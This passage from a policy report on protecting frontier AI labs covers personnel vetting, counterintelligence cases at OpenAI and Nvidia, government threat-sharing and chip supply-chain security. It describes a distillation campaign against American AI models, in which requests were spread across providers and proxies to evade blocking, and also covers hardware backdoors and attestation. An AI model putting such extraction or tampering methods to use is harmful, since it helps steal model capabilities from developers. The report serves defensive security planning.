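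SenL therefore relies heavily on controls that still work when vetting fails. Two authorised people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve critical operations on protected weights. A lab can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them so that neither can act alone. Two people must also be present at all times in the secure areas that house the protected network. Anyone below SenL-5, including a SenL-4 employee, needs a constant escort.

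Vetting and the two-person rule reinforce each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lab has 50 custodians and each has an independent 1% chance of working for a foreign state. The chance that at least one does is about 39%, and the chance that at least two do is about 9%. If better vetting halved the individual risk to 0.5%, the chance of at least two would fall by more than two thirds, to about 2.6%.

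The real risks would not be independent. An intelligence service that has recruited one custodian can use that person to find a second, and an honest custodian might approve a request without looking at it closely. Rotating the pairs would help prevent collusion, but it would not make custodians check requests more carefully.

The March draft left open whether private vetting would be enough. A later working revision of the control, SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, sets out two ways to vet people who can enter the weight enclaves without an escort. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and adjudicates. The task force says this gives "the strongest assurance" but may need new legal authority. The other is SenL, which labs can use without government participation.

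SenL has therefore gone from the default to the alternative when government does not take part. Government reinvestigation rules would replace the 13- to 18-month cycle for anyone on the partnership path. The task force also calls vetting at the highest tiers an active area of research, even though labs are supposed to meet the requirement by 2028/2029. The revision is still uneven, as the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* keeps the March wording, which requires a SenL-5 clearance for unescorted entry to the secure areas.

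Perhaps the most interesting change is the task force's qualification that SenL would benefit greatly from information the government could share. A lab might then do the interviews, monitoring and rescreening itself while an agency checked names against its files. This would require much less from the government than issuing clearances, but it would give the lab information that no private investigator can sell.

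### What nuclear plants do

Nuclear plant operators already screen private-sector employees under a federal law, without requiring security clearances for all of them. The Atomic Energy Act requires operators to fingerprint people who will have unescorted access to a plant, so that the FBI can check their criminal records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's access rule adds a psychological assessment and checks of identity, past jobs, credit and reputation. Supervisors and colleagues must watch for changes in behaviour. Operators repeat the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, and a separate rule requires random drug and alcohol tests.

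The operator still decides whom to let in, but the law requires it to vet them. The law also gives the operator access to FBI records that an ordinary employer could not see, makes it easier to justify a check as relevant to the job, and prevents a competitor from recruiting people by promising not to vet them.

RAND studied seven compliance regimes, including the nuclear industry's, for lessons about AI security. The comparison is strongest for people who can enter a data centre or access the weights, since they resemble nuclear plant workers who can reach vital equipment. It works less well for a research scientist whose most valuable asset is an idea.

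Nuclear screening also looks mainly for people who are unreliable, dangerous or likely to commit sabotage. A well-trained foreign agent may have no debts, no convictions and excellent references. Copying the nuclear system would probably fix a lab's problem with criminal records, but it would not give the lab a full counterintelligence investigation.

The nuclear rule is helpful in that it does not limit access to citizens. It requires operators to verify the immigration status of foreign workers, which implies that some will be approved. Security clearances are far harder for non-citizens to get.

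### Foreign researchers

The government normally gives clearances only to US citizens. It can grant a limited authorisation to a foreigner with rare and badly needed expertise, but not for Top Secret material. Much of the workforce at a frontier lab has expertise of this kind. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad.

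A clearance rule would not exclude all of that 70%, because the figure includes naturalised citizens, who can hold clearances, and Americans with foreign degrees. But the rule could still exclude enough people to do serious damage. Of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38% had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. China is also trying to recruit researchers, so those shut out of American labs could work there instead.

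Companies that handle export-controlled technology have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Employers therefore use technology control plans, which specify who may see what and under which conditions. Just Security recommends that labs adopt such plans. It also suggests logging the prompts given to internal models and their outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file.

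The plans would also include vetting based on risk. Most employees would need only a status check and a check against official lists. Those who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous weapons knowledge would answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. A rule for defence exports already takes these "substantive contacts" into account, which makes it possible to judge a person's circumstances without treating nationality alone as proof of risk. The strictest checks would be for the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards, and labs could use the government's SEAD 4 guidelines for them.

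Chinese nationals are a hard case for this approach. Export rules contain exceptions for nationals of partner countries but no comparable exception for Chinese nationals, so some would need individual licences. The rules for military technology are stricter, with a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security argues that labs would have to exclude these employees from certain weapons-related tests, but not necessarily deny them access to the models.

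The government has not solved this problem in its own research centres either. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025) is the record of a hearing on foreigners working at the Energy Department's national laboratories, which also do classified work. Those laboratories evidently find it useful to admit people whom a citizens-only rule would exclude.

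Vetting is harder when a person has spent their life abroad, whoever does it. A Chinese university may not help an American investigator, and people in China may be afraid to speak freely. Lyons adds that Chinese citizens can face prison if they refuse to cooperate with their government. A loyal researcher with parents in Shanghai might pass every check and still come under pressure later. The SL5 Task Force has not yet decided what screening would be equivalent for non-citizens and for staff in offices abroad.

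The government can help labs vet staff without granting clearances. Feith asks agencies to give labs vetting and investigative support, and a June 2026 presidential memorandum offers help with vetting. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep sensitive findings to themselves and send a lab only a recommendation about access. This would address Lyons' worry about showing the candidate an intelligence assessment. But it would also make it hard for a researcher who lost a job to challenge the decision, especially if the agency had confused them with someone of the same name.

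### Knowledge in people's heads

Researchers need to understand one another's work to make progress, so a lab cannot limit knowledge of its methods to a few custodians, as it can limit access to its weights. The two-person rule does not help either, because one scientist can explain an important training method over dinner without a colleague's approval.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists about threats to research methods and interviewed eight experts. Their list of human attacks includes bribery, extortion, seduction, placing a candidate in a job, coaxing a secret out of someone in conversation and approaching former employees. An employee who says too much at a conference may be loyal, so neither a polygraph nor an intelligence check would identify the risk.

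Their recommended levels treat vetting as one measure among many. Level 3 includes screening new hires and software that looks for unusual behaviour. Level 4 adds reporting of relationships, review of publications and compulsory holidays, during which a colleague covering someone's work might notice something odd. They call for government-cleared staff "or an equivalent verification process" only at level 5. They don't say what would count as equivalent, and the SL5 Task Force is still trying to settle that.

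Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still regard compartmentalisation as the main defence. A foreign agent placed in one compartment should not be able to learn the lab's entire method. They consider clearances a more direct but still imperfect defence against planted agents. Compartments can also hinder research, since a researcher might make a discovery by combining two ideas that the rules keep apart. The experts largely agreed that strong security was useful and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the expense.

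Requiring clearances to protect this kind of secret would exclude many of the people who produce the knowledge and do little to stop loyal employees from talking too freely. Vetting a few custodians to government standards looks far more practical than clearing everyone who has a valuable idea.

### How much better is a clearance?

Agencies can search records that companies cannot, punish lies on official forms and sometimes use a polygraph. These legal differences are well established, but it is an assumption that they help catch many more agents of a top state. Neither the RAND reports nor the SL5 Task Force gives a detection rate for government or private vetting, and cleared people have betrayed serious secrets before. Three of the 20 specialists in RAND's workshop had expertise in human intelligence attacks, so the group's judgement is informed opinion rather than a measurement.

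The polygraph has the clearest public evidence of any part of the vetting process, and it is discouraging. In 2003 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A fairly accurate test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. If the test were lenient enough to flag only about 40 innocent people, it would miss eight of the ten spies. Agencies may still value the polygraph because it frightens people into confessing, but labs probably lose less protection from the legal ban on using it than it first appears.

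The timing of recruitment matters more. According to the indictment of the former Google engineer Leon Ding, Google hired him in 2019 and he began copying files in 2022, so even an excellent investigation in 2019 might have found nothing. Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China. Government travel records might have exposed this, but so might a company system that compared his badge scans with the location of his logins.

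Government vetting probably helps most when an agency already has information about the applicant, such as a hidden link to a foreign intelligence service. It probably adds less when someone becomes an agent years after joining, because the lab can watch its own systems more closely than an outside investigator can. Even the government may have few records to search on someone who has spent most of their life in China. These are inferences from what governments and labs can each see, but they suggest that checking applicants against intelligence files would provide much of the assurance labs lack, without the trouble of a full clearance.

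An agency could test this with a lab that had already completed SenL vetting. The agency would check the same staff against its own records, count how many it would have kept away from the weights, and note why. The count would show how often the government's records would have changed a decision, though both kinds of vetting could still miss the same spy.

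## Counterintelligence and classified threat intelligence

Intelligence agencies gather information by eavesdropping on foreign governments, recruiting people inside them and comparing reports from many victims. Counterintelligence uses methods like these to find, watch and disrupt foreign spies. AI labs have begun hiring people who used to do this work for the government, but those people lose access to current secrets when they leave government.

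### What an agency can see

Suppose an intelligence officer in Beijing wants to recruit an engineer at a frontier lab. The officer looks into the engineer's debts, relatives and ambitions, arranges an introduction, builds a friendship and, perhaps a year later, asks for a document. The lab is unlikely to notice until the engineer does something odd at work.

American agencies may have several earlier chances. The NSA can intercept the officer's messages to headquarters. The CIA may have a source in the officer's own service who has seen the engineer's name. If the FBI becomes suspicious, it can follow the engineer after work and, with a court's permission, read private messages. A lab could hire a private detective to watch someone in public, but it can't lawfully do the rest.

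The case of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), shows how an agency and a company can work together. Xu cultivated engineers at Western aviation firms by inviting them to give talks in China. After he approached an engineer at GE Aviation, the company cooperated with the FBI, and the engineer kept writing to Xu under the bureau's direction. Xu travelled to Belgium for a meeting in 2018, and police arrested him there. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. GE could provide the engineer and some documents that were safe to send, but it could not have run the operation.

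Xu was also handling a student in Chicago and had asked the student for background reports on engineers and scientists, some of whom worked at defence contractors. None of the employers could have connected those reports with the invitations to GE's engineer.

Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). One lab may see only a single strange application, while a government agency that hears from five labs would see a pattern. The labs could look for patterns themselves if they were willing to share applicants' details with competitors, but they still might not learn which government was responsible.

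Intelligence agencies can also miss threats, because they don't normally see a lab's logs and US law restricts how they may spy on people inside the country. A lab may therefore be better able than the NSA to detect a foreign agent who is careful on the phone.

### What the labs are buying

Labs are quickly building their own counterintelligence teams. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, Ma (2026) reports figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs data, which tracks hiring. Anthropic hired 9 people for these roles in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most salaries ranged from $200,000 to $500,000.

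These counts are rough because Revelio relies heavily on online profiles and job advertisements, which may not fully describe former spies' work. It is also unclear how many of the recruits hunt for foreign agents and how many do related jobs, such as tracking hacker groups.

Even so, money does not seem to be the main obstacle. At those salaries, Anthropic's 33 recruits would cost roughly $7 million to $17 million a year, less than a tenth of the reported cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that there were too few experienced people to meet the demand. Since people learn this work mainly in government, higher salaries may for some years draw experts out of the agencies more than they increase the total number of experts.

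The labs have also recruited former senior government officials. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who used to run cybersecurity at the NSA.

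People like these know what a recruitment attempt looks like, how to investigate an employee without alerting them, and which official to call. However, they must still keep old secrets, and their knowledge of a foreign service's methods goes out of date.

Much of the remaining work requires no access to secret information. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" in OpenAI's offices and staff at Anthropic who watch for risks among their colleagues. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit its Superintelligence Lab's building. Companies can also teach staff how spies make contact. Eric O'Neill, who used to do counterintelligence for the FBI, told Fortune that an approach might begin over drinks, through a business introduction or on a dating app. He listed warning signs such as a relationship that moves unusually fast and encouragement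 to keep secrets.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television and hidden it in toilet paper. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there for about two days. The official account is the Department of Justice's press release, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

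The company called the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations. The following account of his conduct is their allegation, which they would have to prove at trial.

OpenAI found the recorder and supplied much of the early evidence. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a specialised OpenAI team discovered it while sweeping the room for bugs. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. According to the FBI, he had also asked a productivity tool about meeting rooms, their calendars and where the company's leaders worked. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to understand the device and work out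 who had planted it. The FBI doesn't routinely search private conference rooms, so without OpenAI's team it might never have learned of the recorder.

But OpenAI could see little of Alfozan's life outside work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), prosecutors told the court that he had exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. The royal wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and Alfozan replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. Investigators also found a note headed "Riyadh tasks" and a one-way booking to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after the arrest. Prosecutors said a Saudi military official later booked and paid for a flight for Alfozan's family, and that his wife left the country.

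OpenAI could have dismissed him without the FBI, but he might then have caught his flight, and the company would probably never have learned about the messages. The messages do not prove that the Saudi government ordered the recording. When the arrest became public, neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence that any information had leaked.

A company usually wants a suspected spy out of the building at once, but investigators may want to see what the suspect does next. OpenAI said that it restricted Alfozan's access, placed him on leave and agreed the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. On 5 October, however, he allegedly got back into the conference room and looked behind the television. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security, though the visit also gave prosecutors footage of him apparently checking for the device.

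The case is good evidence that a team paid for by a lab can catch an insider, but weaker evidence about how such a team would do against a top state operation. OpenAI described the recorder as sophisticated, but the one in the FBI's photograph is branded Seeed Studio, a company that sells electronics to hobbyists, and Alfozan allegedly asked a chatbot for help building and installing such a device. An experienced service would probably have given its agent better equipment and told him not to ask a chatbot for help.

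Earlier intelligence might not have helped much either. If an agency had read the WhatsApp messages in May 2026, it would have learned only that somebody in Riyadh wanted to hire a Saudi engineer. Many foreign researchers receive such offers, and a lab that treated each one as a sign of espionage would soon lose most of its foreign researchers.

### The Nvidia affair

US agencies were reportedly the first to notice the danger at Nvidia. Jensen Huang lost his job as the company's chief executive in November 2026 over an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, which has featured in a chip-smuggling investigation. Ma reports that US officials believe the MSS recruited her, and that surveillance reportedly showed her passing information to Beijing. China has denied any espionage. Nvidia's board opened an investigation but does not think the affair compromised national security or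 company secrets.

Officials have also described her role in milder terms. They told congressional staff that the MSS may have been watching her and had sought information from her after the affair began, according to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO* (2026). That would not necessarily make her an MSS agent, and she may be partly its victim.

Officials seem to have been worried about her for months, whatever her role was. An intelligence memo calling her an MSS asset circulated among policymakers in the spring, according to a report in The Times cited in *Why Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Affair Is Washington’s Business* (Stauffer, 2026), a commentary on a partisan website. Esposito (2026) writes in *Trump’s Billionaire Pal Targeted in Mystery Woman Spy Plot* that President Trump did not tell Jensen Huang what intelligence officials had found.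 Huang meanwhile kept his access to the president and senior officials.

If the reports are accurate, the agencies had intelligence that Nvidia could not have bought at any price and that its own security staff could hardly have discovered. The staff could not intercept Chinese communications, and few corporate security teams would investigate the private life of the person who runs their company.

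The case also shows that an agency can have such intelligence without the company benefiting from it. The FBI sometimes gives people targeted by foreign spies a private warning, called a defensive briefing. Warning Jensen Huang would have been risky, because he might have refused to believe it or told Alice Huang. O'Neill says that executives may be too emotionally involved to listen by the time a security professional speaks up, and he recommends giving others at the company a way to intervene. In this case, that might have meant briefing the board.

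Officials may have had a good reason to keep quiet, because a warning can ruin an investigation and Trump has said that the FBI is investigating the affair (Tom's Hardware, *President Trump says the FBI is investigating Jensen Huang’s affair*). But the delay left Nvidia unable to protect itself against a risk that people in Washington were discussing.

### How a secret reaches a company

Agencies have three main ways to tell a company about a secret threat, and the company gives up something with each.

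| Route | Who can read it | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Classified briefing | Employees with clearances, usually in a secure room | Freedom to tell colleagues why they must act |
| Declassified summary | People the agency chooses | Details that could identify the source |
| Public advisory | Everyone, including the attackers | Secrecy, and often time |

A classified briefing contains the most detail, but only employees with government security clearances can attend. A lab's security chief might learn that a foreign service is exploiting a particular piece of equipment, and then have to persuade uncleared engineers to replace it over the weekend without saying why. This is easier if the engineers trust the security chief, and if several people have clearances, including someone who understands the systems well enough to ask the right questions.

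Analysts can write a less secret version of a report for a wider audience. They might leave out the date of an intercepted call or the name of the unit that made it, but the shorter text may still contain what a defender needs, such as an internet address to block. Officials call the boundary between the two versions a tear line, because staff could once tear off the bottom of the page and hand it over.

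Agencies can share only what they have collected, and they collect what policymakers ask for. Without a standing request for intelligence on state threats to AI systems, an intercepted remark about a lab's data centre may go unread because analysts are looking for other things. Nevo therefore wants the intelligence agencies to set up dedicated collection and analysis of these threats, with both regular and emergency reports to industry. He also wants faster clearances for key employees.

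Information also has to flow from companies to the government. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) pointed to two NSA bodies, the AI Security Center and the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, that can tell companies about threats and use companies' reports to guide government operations or warn other likely targets. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, asked Congress to prioritise staffing such organisations.

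Military investigators say they are helping firms guard against foreign spies, but some executives call the help one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Some imbalance is probably unavoidable, because a company can usually give an agency its logs more easily than the agency can explain what it found in them.

### Why agencies hold back

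An agency that acts on secret intelligence may reveal how it got it. Suppose the NSA overhears an MSS officer boasting about recruiting an engineer, and the lab dismisses the engineer a week later. If only five people in Beijing knew about the recruitment, the MSS will question all five and check their phones. The NSA could lose a source that was also providing intelligence about Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

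Agencies ration warnings because acting on one can expose its source. As an illustration, if each warning acted on has a 10% chance of exposing the source, the agency can expect to give about ten before it loses the source. It will want to use them where they matter most, so a lab competes for warnings with soldiers, diplomats and every other company that the source knows something about.

Agencies can reduce this risk by giving the recipient another way to explain the discovery. During the Second World War, the British often knew from decoded messages where enemy supply ships would be. They sent reconnaissance aircraft to "find" the ships before attacking, so that the crews would blame the aircraft. A lab could similarly start a routine audit of everyone's access and find the engineer's downloads that way. This takes time, and the audit has to convince someone who may suspect its purpose.

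Officials have reasons for caution besides secrecy. The intelligence may be wrong, and acting on it could end an innocent employee's career. Officials may be gathering evidence for a trial. They may also worry that the company will leak what they share, particularly if they believe a foreign service already has someone inside.

A 2015 US directive requires intelligence agencies to warn people who face a threat of murder, serious injury or kidnapping, with some exceptions, including to protect sources. It does not cover the theft of model weights, so it does not oblige an agency that learns of a planned theft to tell the lab, though the agency may have good reasons to do so.

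### Warnings that a lab can't use

A warning also has to be something the lab can act on. It is true that Chinese intelligence is interested in labs' researchers, but every lab has already heard this. A warning that names an employee is much more useful, but the lab may be unable to dismiss that person if it cannot explain its reasons to them or to a court. The lab might be able to move them quietly to less sensitive work, though a capable spy would notice.

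The most useful warnings may be incomplete ones that a lab can combine with its own records. Suppose an agency knows only that somebody on a team of 200 met a foreign intelligence officer in Vienna one weekend. The lab can check who was on holiday, whose logins came from Austria and who had recently opened relevant documents. That might leave three names, which neither the agency nor the lab could have produced alone. The lab needs good logs and discreet investigators before the warning arrives, and it can buy both.

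Sometimes the right person never hears the warning, or doesn't believe it. In September 2015, an FBI agent telephoned the Democratic National Committee to say that hackers linked to Russia had broken into its network. The technician who took the call was not sure the caller worked for the FBI and made only a brief search, and the hackers stayed in the network for months. A lab is less likely to repeat this mistake if it has agreed with the agencies in advance whom they should call and how that person can check the caller's identity.

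Secret warnings would make no difference to some attacks. Lohn told the commission that most major past intrusions resulted from poor basic security, such as default passwords and unencrypted data. That record probably overstates the role of poor basic security, since so many state attacks stay secret. Intelligence about the difficult routes of attack also becomes more useful to a lab as it closes the easy ones.

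### What agencies can say in public: the distillation advisory

In September 2026, three agencies published a warning that anybody could read. It concerned distillation, the practice of training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Chinese companies had been using it to copy the abilities of American ones. In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that these firms had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. (CISA is the US agency for civilian cybersecurity.)

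The advisory shows why comparing cases from different companies helps. The firms spread their requests over several AI providers, cloud platforms and resellers so that no single company would see the whole campaign. They used a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" to get round geographic limits, and their systems switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. A lab that blocked 1,000 suspicious accounts could not tell whether it had stopped the campaign or diverted it to a cloud company.

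Still, the labs did not need the agencies to discover the problem. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) notes that Anthropic had made similar accusations in February. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House memo of 23 April that accused mostly China-based actors. The agencies issued their joint advisory on 8 September, more than six months after Anthropic's public complaint.

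The government added its own judgement that the campaigns were "likely" taking place with the Chinese government's awareness, which a company would struggle to establish. It also gave smaller cloud providers and resellers, who may have no intelligence staff, a common description of the methods and advice on how to detect them. One of its three main recommendations was that organisations share intelligence with each other, and the agencies' warning gives lawyers at a reluctant company a reason to agree to this.

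Publishing an advisory about distillation was probably easier than publishing one about a human spy would be. Much of the evidence of distillation is in the companies' own records, so describing it reveals few government sources, and defenders can start looking for a method the day they read about it. If an agency learned that an engineer was working for the MSS, a public advisory would help the MSS but not the lab.

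Even a public warning may leave out a lot. The House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) November joint report on Chinese AI models includes a set of recommendations on sharing threat information, but it also has a classified annex that most of the American companies using those models presumably cannot read.

### Testing a lab with secret tools

An agency could attack a lab, with permission, and show it what worked, instead of telling it how a state would attack. Security specialists call a group that does this a red team. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises on strategically important AI systems, led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would try physical break-ins and deception as well as hacking, and some tests would begin with an employee's login to imitate a rogue insider. Labs would have to repair critical weaknesses quickly.

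Private firms already sell similar tests, but Nevo argues for involving the government because it can use techniques that commercial testers cannot copy, above all exploiting flaws that the software's makers do not know about. Security specialists call these flaws zero-days because the maker has had no days to fix them. Intelligence agencies keep some zero-days secret to use against foreign targets.

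An agency would be reluctant to use its best undisclosed software flaws to test a lab. The lab's monitoring might record the attack, and its engineers would want to fix the flaw and tell the manufacturer. The agency would then lose a way into foreign computers and gain only one test result. The US government already has a formal process for deciding whether to keep or disclose each flaw it finds, and officials would have to weigh the value of testing a lab in the same way.

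A lab can learn most of the same things more cheaply by giving its testers control of one server, as if an unknown flaw had let them in, and seeing how far they get. Commercial testers do this often. The test shows whether the lab's other defences would contain a breach, but not how likely the breach was. An agency could improve a private test by advising the lab which starting points are realistic, without using or describing any secret flaw.

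AI is also reducing the government's advantage in finding zero-days. Lohn told the commission in April 2026 that AI companies had a backlog of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities, so many that Anthropic had not released its full list. A lab can use such vulnerabilities to test its own defences. They also give foreign services another reason to break in, because a stolen list could be used to attack many other organisations. The agencies probably keep a clearer lead in knowing how foreign services combine hacking with bribery, burglary and tampering, which a model cannot learn from software alone.

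Passing such a test would not prove that a lab could withstand a top state operation. The testers would have weeks rather than years, and would have to obey rules that a foreign intelligence service would ignore, such as not threatening an engineer's parents. A failure is more informative, but only if the agency can explain it to the people who have to fix it. If the report is classified and the engineers have no clearances, the lab may learn only that the testers got in.

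### The July 2026 hearing

Congress has heard complaints that nobody in government is clearly responsible for this work. On 21 July 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on emerging threats 25 years after the 11 September attacks. Former officials told the committee that the intelligence agencies needed to devote more resources to protecting AI companies, as Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports.

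Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that an officer of China's Ministry of State Security today would be looking at the companies that build frontier models. He argued that counterintelligence could no longer consist mainly of government spies protecting government secrets. H. R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that the response had "lagged way behind" because, after 2001, counterterrorism drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms.

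Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought AI would change counterintelligence by making new kinds of analysis possible for detecting human spies. That could help both labs and agencies, though a lab would be analysing its own staff's behaviour, while an agency could also analyse the behaviour of the foreign intelligence service. Seth Jones, a former Special Operations Command official, warned that many US states were poorly equipped to track Chinese espionage.

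The House Intelligence Committee (2026) had already said that "significant gaps" in federal counterintelligence were prompting U.S. states to do more when it announced a 15 July hearing on their efforts. Days before that hearing, the FBI announced 113 arrests of foreign spies and a 53% increase in counterintelligence arrests, according to Legis1 (2026). Neither figure shows how many spies the FBI missed, or how many of those arrested had any connection to AI. After the arrest at OpenAI, FBI director Kash Patel called protecting this technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

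In separate testimony to the committee, Feith said that a startup can become strategically important within months, crossing what he calls a "counterintelligence threshold". The US government has no systematic way to notice this, he said, and often finds out only when the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in. He wants the intelligence agencies to lead a formal effort to identify such companies and learn how China is targeting them. OpenAI and Anthropic crossed the threshold long ago, but the government might not have identified a small firm that supplies them with software or security equipment.

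The government has clearer plans for protecting quantum research than for protecting AI. Recent executive orders assigned the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spies. The White House has also told national security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI, but according to Defense One, it had not created an equivalent counterintelligence framework as of the July hearing. A lab that finds a bug in a conference room can call the FBI, as OpenAI did. But if an agency sees the danger first, as reportedly happened with Nvidia, someone in government must be responsible for deciding whom to call.

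## Trusted hardware and secure buildings

A lab can sweep its own conference rooms for bugs, but it cannot search the factories that make its chips. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run frontier models, pass through several companies and usually several countries before they reach a data centre. A foreign intelligence service could tamper with them along the way, or exploit a weakness that the designers left by accident.

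### From the design to the data centre

NVIDIA, the largest seller of accelerators, designs its chips but relies on other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Other firms supply the memory, and contract manufacturers assemble the parts into servers. Buyers see more of this process the further along it is, but problems are cheaper to fix early.

| Step | What a buyer can check | What it takes on trust | What a government could add |
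|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Advertised features, and any documents the vendor agrees to show | That the full design has no hidden weakness | Secret knowledge of flaws that states exploit |
| Manufacture | Whether sample chips behave as specified | That the factory made exactly what the designer sent | Intelligence about spies in the factory |
| Assembly | X-rays, materials and software signatures | The suppliers' own suppliers | Power to make firms reveal where parts come from |
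| Shipping | Seals, couriers and tracking | That nobody opened a crate and resealed it | Intelligence about intercepted shipments |
| Use and updates | The lab's own logs and staff | That the vendor's signing keys are safe | A warning that a foreign service has stolen a key |

The design is especially hard to check. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank consulted 21 specialists, warns that today's AI hardware probably has poor defences against side-channel attacks, in which someone works out a device's secrets by measuring its power use or emissions. Independent researchers struggle to investigate because chipmakers keep their designs private.

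Researchers at North Carolina State University (2025) found a flaw in machine-learning accelerators that leaks facts about the data used to train a model. It doesn't reveal the model itself, and there is no suggestion that anyone planted it. A buyer who tested only whether the hardware worked as advertised would have had no reason to notice it.

A chip factory could also add circuitry that was not in the design. In 2016, University of Michigan researchers showed that someone there could hide a backdoor about the size of a single logic gate, one of the tiny circuits that make up a processor. The backdoor stayed dormant until a program ran an unusual sequence of instructions, so ordinary tests were very unlikely to trigger it. Thiergart and colleagues warn in the SL5 Task Force's draft standard that a backdoor added during manufacture can bypass every other protection on the chip.

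Guo and Tomlinson (2026) note in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that factory tests miss many defective chips, which can later produce wrong results without warning. The tests would presumably be even less likely to catch a flaw that a saboteur had designed to pass them than an accidental one.

Thiergart and colleagues ask labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, and to X-ray critical components, analyse their materials and test them electrically. A lab can buy all of this, but its chance of finding an altered chip depends on how many there are. Suppose a lab buys 100,000 accelerators and inspects 300. If an attacker altered 1,000, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the attacker altered only ten, the chance is about 3%, and the inspectors still have to recognise the alteration. Ten altered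 chips could be enough if the attacker can get them into the right servers.

Inspectors do better when they know there is something to find. In 1984 the NSA shipped about ten tonnes of equipment home from the American embassy in Moscow and examined it. X-rays showed that the Soviets had hidden bugs inside IBM electric typewriters to capture what the staff typed. Some of the bugs had been there for years, and the Soviets could switch them off when inspectors came. The Americans searched so thoroughly because a friendly government had found a bug in its own equipment and warned them. A company can pay for X-rays but cannot buy such a warning.

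American agencies also have experience of tampering with equipment themselves. A 2010 NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden describes intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing surveillance devices and sending the packages on to their destinations. A lab can make this harder with trusted couriers and tamper-evident seals, but an agency that has intercepted shipments can better judge whether the seals would work.

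The risk continues after installation. Most servers contain a small separate processor, called a baseboard management controller, that lets staff restart and repair the machine remotely. Guo and Tomlinson warn that it works independently of the operating system and can change how the server starts up. An attacker who controls it may be able to plant software that survives a complete reinstallation of the operating system. The lab can reduce this risk without government help by isolating the network that connects these controllers and checking every update.

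### The protections that SL5 asks for

Since a lab cannot watch the whole supply chain, the SL5 Task Force wants accelerators that protect a model even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. Each chip would contain a root of trust, a protected component with a secret key built in at the factory. When the chip starts, it would check that the manufacturer has signed its basic software and record what it has loaded.

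The chip can then sign that record with its key, a procedure called attestation. Before the lab's systems send any weights, they check the signature to confirm that they are connected to a genuine chip running approved software. This check doesn't rely on information about the chip from the host computer, the ordinary server around the accelerator.

The weights arrive encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the accelerator's memory before decrypting the weights, and it encrypts any output that has to leave before restoring that access. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues want, the accelerator controls this isolation, so an attacker with full control of the host cannot switch it off. Accelerators also encrypt the data they exchange, in case someone taps the connections between them.

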